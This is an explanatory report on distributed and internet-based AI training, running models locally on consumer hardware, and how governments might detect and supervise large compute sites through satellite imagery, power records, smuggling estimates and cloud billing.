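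The plan depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens per update, compared with at most 63 million for DeepSeek-V3. A larger batch means fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves each update. Epoch AI extrapolated the acceptable size from much smaller experiments, which seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concluded that moving data would limit runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations unless developers increased the batch size aggressively.

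Companies have trained models across several sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is building a network between its Fairwater sites for this purpose. All of these use data parallelism over fast connections.

Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over slower links, of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Sending a single 16-bit update for this model would take 38 to 96 seconds at that speed, far too long to do at every training step. The run used a new version of DiLoCo in which no site waits for all the others. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text.

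This version also makes training less vulnerable to hardware failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 13 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work only 18% of the time, or 40% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share to 86%. The team used only thousands of physical chips, so the result depends on how realistic the simulated failures are.

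Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there. Long connections add points of failure, and fibre that crosses state borders requires many permits. A single site can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Epoch AI thinks companies will turn to several sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts, and that each site will still draw hundreds of megawatts or more.

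### Training runs over the internet

Smaller organisations have used the same methods to train models with hardware from many owners. The table lists three of the best-documented runs. The total training compute for Covenant-72B is estimated with a standard approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers with eight H100s each |
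| Covenant-72B (published March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 outside GPUs at a time and 44 of the organiser's own |

The company Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 training run and chose the participants. Their computers calculated for 38 minutes to complete each 100 steps, then took about 8 minutes to exchange updates.

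Covenant-72B is the largest of the three by total computation. Anyone could take part, and at least 70 participants did over the run. The organisers paid them through a blockchain, and a program checked whether each update improved the model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model answered 67.1% of questions correctly. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%.

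Neither of these two runs used hardware resembling a home PC. The B200 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and eight of them draw about 8 kW, not counting the rest of the server. Participants in Covenant-72B owned or rented servers with eight B200s each, almost certainly in data centres or well-equipped server rooms. Seventeen of these servers contain 136 GPUs, about as many as two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

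0G Labs, a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over connections of 1 Gbit/s. The release does not state how much text the company used, and a large model trained on little text can take less computation than a small one trained on a lot. The company also has a commercial interest in the claim.

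Pluralis-8B comes closest to training on home computers. Pluralis Research allowed gaming cards, workstation cards and one model of data-centre card, the L40S. It excluded more powerful chips to test its system under difficult conditions. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and 55% of them had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090).

Other details suggest that many of these machines were not ordinary PCs. Each needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 Mbit/s. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, whereas a gaming PC usually has 16 to 64 GB. That much memory is typical of servers with several GPUs, and some participants probably rented such servers by the hour. Avraham and colleagues mention a failure at a rental company as one possible reason many machines once left at the same moment.

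Pluralis itself supplied much of the computing capacity. It ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on 24 of its own data-centre machines, and placed four more in each of the five middle parts. The 24 machines' peak speed works out at 504 teraFLOP/s each, the same as one RTX PRO 6000. If all 44 machines had this card, Pluralis provided about 56% of the run's total peak speed, which was equivalent to only about 40 H100s.

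The system worked well at this size. It processed 63% as much text per unit of peak speed as an ordinary H100 cluster, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its GPUs averaged 24% of their peak speed, below the 29% assumed for the 965,000 gaming cards. The model's training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, but that run used the same compression and covered less than half of the training, so it is weak evidence of how much the compression itself harmed training.

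### How far internet training could grow

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training models together. The post estimates that internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower than that of a data centre. A 400 Gbit/s data-centre link is 4,000 times faster than a 100 Mbit/s home upload, but compressing data and exchanging it infrequently can make up for even that difference.

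Epoch AI, which has no such commercial interest, largely agrees about the technology. INTELLECT-1 used only local training and 8-bit updates, and Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so the run could use about 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates in the background might add another factor of four. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not yet tested many of these methods at scale or in combination.

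The optimistic case also rests on past growth. According to Epoch AI, the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

More recent runs cast doubt on that. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 15 months earlier, in late 2024. That is roughly fivefold growth per year, no faster than the growth of the largest runs overall. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but Covenant-72B still used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, which was several months old by then.

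The gap in speed may be even wider. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times below a leading AI data centre. The figures from Lidin and colleagues imply much less. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, a round lasted about 21 minutes, and on average 16.9 participants contributed:

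6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 11.8 × 10⁶ × 16.9 ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, the gap would be more than 4,000-fold. It is unclear why the two figures differ so much, though Epoch AI may have counted hardware that did not contribute to this run.

Whether internet projects can catch up depends mostly on how much hardware people would contribute. Epoch AI considers the volunteer project Folding@home, which reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A network that sustained this speed on AI training for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. The 12,000 H100-equivalents that one actor might plausibly assemble from gaming GPUs would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in the same time, if they ran at 30% of their peak speed and lost no time to communication. The two results are close but not fully independent, because the second's assumption about how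 many GPU owners would take part also drew on Folding@home.

Bitcoin is the larger precedent. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre of around a gigawatt. Such a site could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times as many as were used to train Grok 4. But much Bitcoin mining takes place in industrial buildings with large power connections. An AI network that grew in the same way would probably consist of many data centres with different owners, and homes would contribute little.

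Participation so far has been tiny compared with what a large training run would need. Pluralis never admitted more than about 60 outside machines at once. Although it rejected nearly all requests because the run was full, those requests came from only 612 internet addresses. A run of Grok 4's size would need over a thousand times as many participants, each with an RTX 5090. More people might have applied to Pluralis if there had been more places or better rewards.

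Epoch AI concludes that internet-based projects could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the size of the leading runs this decade. Companies that can afford a data centre have little reason to use a slower, less reliable network. However, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve, so these projects could still produce useful models some time after the leading companies do.

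### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Writing the answers is inference, which each machine can do alone. The machine only has to download the current model from time to time and send back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 100 Mbit/s connection uploads in a few thousandths of a second. The machines can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep writing answers while they download the next one.

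In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part, and that the machines writing answers used four times as much computation as the ones adjusting the parameters. About 80% of the computation therefore needed no fast connection between machines.

Memory remains a limit, because a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form takes up 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Each download takes about 12 minutes at 703 Mbit/s, the median speed in the Pluralis run, or almost an hour and a half at 100 Mbit/s. The machines that update the parameters still have to exchange gradients, and they need several times as much memory as those that only generate answers.

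Epoch AI expects larger internet-based projects of this kind. It also thinks a future 10-gigawatt cluster would use much of its capacity for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training text, which would make the work easier to divide among sites. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for its larger project, INTELLECT-3.

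## Which models run outside data centres

A PC can do inference on its own, so the size and speed of its memory largely determine which models it can run and how fast.

### How much memory a model needs

The parameters have to be in memory while the model runs:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 32-billion-parameter model from 64 GB to 16 GB. A model with a trillion parameters still takes up 500 GB at 4 bits. Rounding also makes a model somewhat less accurate. In *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter model running on an iPhone 16 Pro answered 42.5% of test questions correctly at 16 bits and 38% at 4 bits.

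The machine also needs working memory, mainly for the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that the model does not have to reprocess that text for every new token. For a text of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI assumes a cache of 6.6 GiB (a GiB is 1.07 GB) and another 2 GiB for software. It also assumes that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, a typical average for 4-bit models. The table applies these assumptions to several machines. The limits for the RTX 4090 and 5090 are Epoch AI's own calculations.

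| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | about 5 billion parameters |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | about 12 billion |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | about 27 billion |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | about 40 billion |
| DGX Spark or Mac with 128 GB | 128 GB | about 220 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | about 1.2 trillion |

Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a summary of the Stanford study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, gives a similar limit of almost 200 billion parameters for models on laptops with 128 GB of memory.

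These limits depend heavily on the size of the cache. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models generate 20,000 tokens per answer, which would enlarge the cache to 15 GiB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Some newer models compress the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, needs only about 265 MiB for 8,500 tokens. With an equally compact cache, a model of about 55 billion parameters would fit on an RTX 5090.

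### Speed for a single user

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia specifies a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s for the RTX 5090. A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 16 GB, all of which the card must read for each token, and this limits it to 1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second. A Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip has a bandwidth of 546 GB/s and reaches at most 34 tokens per second with the same model. It can also run a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too large for the RTX 5090, at up to 16 tokens per second.

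Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token. The Mac then reads only about 2.6 GB per token, which raises the limit to around 200 tokens per second. This design suits desktops with large but fairly slow memory. Actual speeds are below the calculated limit because the formula leaves out the cache and software delays. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) gives 30 to 80 tokens per second for small models on recent laptop and phone chips.

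### Why data centres answer more cheaply

A data centre can read the parameters once and use them to produce the next token for many users, which is called batching. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) shows that the cost per token falls as the batch grows, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. After that, adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, so the two times are equal at:

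batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an RTX 5090 and a 4-bit model, the result is about 29. A single user therefore leaves about 97% of the card's arithmetic capacity idle.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each user submits 8,000 tokens of text and receives 1,000 tokens in reply. The time for the whole batch is whichever of these is longer:

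- arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds × number of users
- memory: 869 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × number of users

A single user would occupy the rack for about 870 milliseconds. A batch of 870 users would take 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds of rack time per user, which is nearly 600 times less. Real systems are slower than this model predicts. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000 after comparing the model with 111 measured runs.

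Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that processing 64 queries together on a single B200 chip, instead of one at a time, reduced the energy per query by a factor of 12 to 20, depending on the model.

At 132 kW and 400,000 tokens per second, the rack uses about 0.33 joules per token. An RTX 5090 gaming card drawing 575 watts and writing 112 tokens per second uses 5.1 joules. The arithmetic per token is similar, because Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, as many as the model on the card. By this rough comparison, the rack uses about a fifteenth of the energy per token and runs a much stronger model.

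Long reasoning makes local inference less attractive. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold per year. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes at least three minutes on the RTX 5090 and ten on the Mac. Long texts also reduce the benefit of batching in a data centre, though it still has a large advantage over a machine with one user. At 25,000 tokens of input, the useful batch in Epoch AI's example shrinks from 870 users to 130, and the saving in rack time falls from nearly 600-fold to about 100-fold.

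A PC can also batch requests if its owner runs several agents at once, but each agent needs its own cache in memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 running a 14-billion-parameter model has enough memory for three agents with 8,000 tokens of context each. A cloud customer can start fifty agents and pay only for the time they run.

### How far models on one gaming card trail the best

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It limited the first group to models of up to 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion in the RTX 5090 period. For each benchmark, it fitted a trend line to each group's top scores and measured the average distance between the two lines.

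| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. GPT-5, released three weeks after the LG model, scored 85%.

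Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag is the longest of the four on LM Arena, where users write their own questions, which is consistent with this warning. The other three results are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

The comparison ends in August 2025, but it can be roughly checked against newer scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9, according to Epoch AI. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), which suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months. The score's uncertainty interval runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be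 anywhere from a few months to more than a year. Alibaba hosts this version on its own servers, and a 4-bit copy at home might do slightly worse.

The eight common GPUs in the Steam table all have 16 GB of memory or less, which limits their owners to models of roughly 12 billion parameters or fewer, unless they accept a much smaller cache. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes open models that run on a PC as accessible to billions of people, but far fewer people can run the models in this comparison at a useful speed.

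### Long agent tasks

Most of these benchmarks consist of separate questions, whereas an agent has to get many steps right in a row. A small difference in accuracy on short questions can therefore become a large one on long tasks. If a model succeeds at 99.5% of steps and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes 78% of 50-step tasks. At 98% per step, it completes only 36%.

*Hera* (2026) compared a model running on the user's device with one in the cloud. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the local model succeeded 48.6% of the time and the cloud model 90.9%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 3.8% and 35.6%. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tested small and large models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families on tasks that involve using several apps, and concluded that small models are not yet ready to do these tasks on their own.

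*OpenJarvis* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. Across eight benchmarks with 508 tasks, the best local model came within 3.2 percentage points of the best cloud model on average and equalled or beat the cloud models on four of the eight. Software may partly explain the smaller gap. When the researchers put local models into two agent programs designed for cloud models, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points, compared with 5.6 to 16.5 points in their own software. The researchers built the system they tested, so an independent test would be useful, but the result suggests that some comparisons underrate local models.

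Developers have also begun to train small models specifically for this work. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta that was trained with the help of a much larger one and runs entirely on consumer hardware. Meta reports good results on planning, using tools and recovering from errors, but this is its assessment of its own model.

Home hardware itself seems to reduce the quality of an agent's work only slightly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same open-weight models on a Mac with 128 GB and on a server with eight H100s. On 245 agent tasks, the Mac's success rate was about two percentage points lower, and it took about 11 times as long. The researchers consider this a sanity check because it covers few tasks. They did not test closed models, so the results do not show how the open-weight models compare with the best systems.

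Several projects combine local and cloud models. In *EdgeWise* (2026), a local model does most of a long coding task and calls a stronger cloud model when it needs help, which cut inference costs by 46% on average. *Hera* estimates that an ideal system would need the cloud model for fewer than a quarter of the steps. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?*, the cloud model writes a program, and the local model interprets the user's private data while the program runs. Adding the local model raised the success rate by 2 to 15 percentage points.

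None of this research gives the gap on agent tasks in months. The lag is 6 to 12 months for short questions and may well be longer for work that takes many steps.

### The strongest open-weight models

Larger open-weight models come closer to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model of any size was about four months behind the best closed one. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

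Epoch AI gives two reasons why this comparison may be too optimistic. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. The comparison also leaves out models that closed-weight developers have built but not released.

Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open-weight model on the index in May 2026. At 4 bits each, its parameters fill the memory of more than six H100s, so it needs a server with eight, which cost about $280,000 in 2025. Sixteen RTX 5090s would have just enough memory for the parameters and would draw 9.2 kW. The Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory could also hold them, but it would have only 12 GB left for everything else, so its owner would have to round the parameters to fewer than 4 bits. An organisation with a server room can therefore run the best open-weight models, but someone with an ordinary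 gaming PC can't.

### How much people use local models

In the most extensive study of what local models could take over, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on about a million queries. They found that local models could handle 88.7% of single questions if each question always went to the model that answers it best. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. Qwen3-32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, handled 69.5%.

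The 88.7% is probably too high, because two of the four sets of questions are multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. On the chat questions, another AI model judged the answers, and a local model only had to match Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model weaker than the best closed ones.

The study also simulated sending easier questions to local models and the rest to a data centre, which saved 64% of the energy with a realistic sorting system. Most of the saving came from using smaller models. A data centre can also run these smaller models, and would use less energy than a PC if it processed questions in large batches.

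In practice, the first generation of PCs with AI hardware did not move much inference out of the cloud, according to *Agents at the Edge*, a presentation by two IDC analysts (Mainelli and Ma, 2026). They report that many software companies did not use the new chips, the expected savings had not appeared and cloud models remained far better.

Internet scans provide direct evidence of a small part of local use. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, it can be reached only from the machine it runs on, but some users make it accessible from the internet, often by mistake. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, based on 293 days of scans by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared regularly and accounted for most of the observations.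 The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model copies used 4-bit formats.

SentinelLABS places 32% of these machines in the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% in telecom and residential networks. A different classification puts 56% in fixed telecom networks, which include home connections. Under either classification, people who run their own copy of a model often do so on a rented machine in a data centre rather than at home or in an office.

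The number of machines counted also depends heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 10,600 publicly accessible Ollama machines in September 2025, only 1,500 of which responded to a test prompt. SentinelLABS counted every machine that appeared over almost ten months. Neither figure includes properly configured machines, which are probably the great majority. Download counts would cover those machines, but one download may serve thousands of people or none.

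Gaming GPUs may generate about 3.5% as many output tokens as AI providers do, though this rough calculation indicates only the order of magnitude. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, about 560 million of those are output. Under the earlier guess that 5% of the 310 million gaming GPUs run AI models for an hour a day, about 650,000 would be generating text at any moment. At 30 tokens per second each, they would generate 19 million tokens per second.

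People spend much of such an hour reading and typing, so gaming PCs' real share is probably lower. Macs and server rooms would add to the share outside data centres. Inference outside data centres therefore probably accounts for a few per cent of all tokens, and most of those tokens come from smaller models.

### One copy and thousands of copies

A person who can run one copy of a strong model may not be able to run many. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens per second the world's 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips could generate running Kimi K2.6. Dividing that estimate by the number of racks gives the average output per rack. The table shows how many racks 10,000 agents would need if each generated 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's calculation.

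| Input per 1,000 tokens written | Tokens per second per rack | Racks for 10,000 agents | Power at 132 kW per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 417,000 | 1 | 0.13 MW |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 3 | 0.4 MW |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 | 34 | 4.5 MW |

Even the smallest of these installations exceeds the 0.1 MW limit for a server room. Agents that work on large software projects need long inputs, so their requirements are closer to those in the bottom row. A server room with several eight-GPU servers might support around 1,000 agents with short inputs, but the same number with the longest inputs would need three or four racks.

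Small models are an exception, because independent copies can run on separate PCs. Under the central assumptions about memory, hours, willingness, software and connections used earlier for gaming PCs, one actor could have about 200,000 suitable GPUs working at any moment:

310 million × 37% × 25% × 1% × 90% × 80% ≈ 200,000

Each could run its own copy of a model with about 5 billion parameters, or somewhat more on the larger cards. These copies could send messages or sort documents in large numbers, but they would be much less capable than Kimi K2.6.

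## How large sites are found and supervised

Anyone who has a trained model's parameters can copy them over the internet, whereas a rack of AI chips weighs more than a tonne and needs a large power supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues from this contrast that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. The paper lists four properties that make this possible. Computing capacity is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is also excludable, meaning that a government or supplier can deny it to someone, and quantifiable, since people can measure, report and verify it. The fourth property is that a few companies dominate several steps in the production of AI chips.

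Almost three years later, the largest sites are still detectable. Epoch AI has used public evidence to locate data centres with about 46% of the world's running AI capacity. A typical 20 MW data centre is harder to detect, and training methods that link several sites mean a regulator would have to find smaller buildings.

Keeping particular users from getting AI chips has become harder, partly because of smuggling and partly because of renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore generally rent them in a third country. A new rule restricted such rentals in November 2026.

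Analysts can count chips fairly well, but they know much less about how the chips are used. The number of operations used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of its risk, because better training methods produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation.

The concentration of suppliers has changed least. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The main exception is China's growing production of its own chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give countries a reason to build separate supply chains.

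### Satellite images, heat and power connections

Commercial satellites can photograph details smaller than half a metre. Analysts can use the images to follow construction and count the cooling units outside a building, which helps them estimate how much heat the operator plans to remove and therefore how much power the site can use. The images cannot show which chips are inside or who uses them. They probably reveal a site reliably only if it needs at least tens of megawatts, since Epoch AI's database is missing many sites below 100 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods.

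Thermal images record the heat that buildings and equipment give off. In those from the American Landsat satellites, each pixel covers about 100 by 100 metres. If all of a site's heat fell within one pixel, it would add:

- 10 watts per square metre for a 0.1 MW site
- 100 watts per square metre for a 1 MW site
- 2,000 watts per square metre for a 20 MW site

Midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. By a rough comparison with that figure, a 20 MW data centre would stand out in a thermal image, a 1 MW site might stand out on a cold night, and a server room would not. In practice, a site would need to use more power than this to be visible, because much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapour and hardly warms any surface. A bakery or factory can also look similar to a data centre.

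Aircraft can take much sharper thermal images. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, used such images to argue that 33 gas turbines were running at Colossus 1, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

Electricity companies know the size of every connection. A 0.1 MW connection attracts no attention, since a supermarket can need more. Far fewer customers need 20 MW, and a data centre differs from most of them by drawing power day and night. Planning files and permits for backup generators often make such projects public before construction begins, but these documents seldom list the number of AI chips planned for the building. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*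 (2026).

### Sales records and smuggled chips

A server maker or distributor knows who ordered each machine and where it went, even for a single-server order. These records are private, and they become outdated if the buyer moves or resells the hardware. Chip designers' published revenue does not show where the hardware is installed.

A smuggled chip still counts towards Nvidia's sales, but these records give the wrong owner and usually the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is the median, and the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

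The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total before allowing for undetected cases:

smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

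Epoch AI estimates the smuggled total at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI gives the rate's plausible range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With the same evidence, a rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

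The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, based on journalists' reports. For most of the period, it assumes each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers imported without going through these sellers. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

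Both calculations include some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but this is not independent confirmation, because it builds on a study that also inspired Epoch AI's second calculation.

The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China would be only about 3% of the AI capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's total. At the top of the estimated range, most of China's AI capacity would be smuggled.

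Even the low estimate exceeds the 195,000 H100s that, gathered in one cluster, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. A single site with 660,000 H100-equivalents would need about 550 MW of IT power with GB200s or 960 MW with H100s, and would almost certainly be visible in satellite images. But if the same chips were divided among 60 sites, each would need only 9 to 16 MW, less than a typical new data centre.

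Smuggled chips are also harder to trace than other hardware without a known address, because a government would first have to find out who has them. Much of the other hardware belongs to hyperscalers, which a government could simply ask where it is.

### What a cloud company can see

The supervision that Heim and colleagues propose relies on billing records and basic usage data, so a cloud company would not need to read a customer's code or data. The bill alone sets an upper limit on the computation:

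maximum FLOP = number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% of peak speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵. Other measurements help identify the type of work. Chips that train a model usually calculate and exchange updates in a regular rhythm for weeks, whereas inference activity rises and falls with user demand.

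A cloud company cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data even from the owner of the machine, could eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. They also say methods for classifying customers' computing work need to become harder to deceive. A customer could, for instance, split a training run across several providers so that none sees all of it.

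Supervision through cloud companies works less well when the developer owns the site. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these developers, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal. The company would then be reporting on itself, which is the weakness the proposal was meant to correct. A regulator would therefore need inspectors, independent measuring devices or employees willing to report violations. Three of the five leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, rely mainly on their own companies' hardware, and together they used about half of the five developers' capacity at the end of 2025. Even a developer that rents may have a provider with an interest in its success, as Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic.

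### Operators of data centres abroad

A government can also use its cloud companies to influence data centres in other countries, because international law lets it regulate those companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how far this would extend American influence in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched 193 countries for data centre projects and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries, with existing and planned investments of $360 billion as of the third quarter of 2024. They used an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand.

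| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies had a higher share of investment, 56%, in projects described as having AI uses. All AI projects for which GPU information was available used American-designed GPUs.

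Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

54% + 46% × 48% ≈ 76%

The United States could therefore claim authority over about three-quarters of the world's capacity. If American companies also ran all the projects with no identified operator, the figure would be 93%. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for AI chips puts 72% in the United States and 10% in China. If the 48% is applied only to the 18% in other countries, the share under potential US authority is about 81%.

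These figures are rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing capacity, information about China is scarce, and some planned sites may never open. About 12% of the projects had already reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. The list of operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space to companies that bring their own servers. A landlord like this knows how much power a customer draws but much less about what the servers do.

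Legal authority does not guarantee control. The host country has its own claim, and Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate. The finding also suggests that a host country does not secure control over a data centre by building it at home if a foreign company runs it.

### Inspections and location checks

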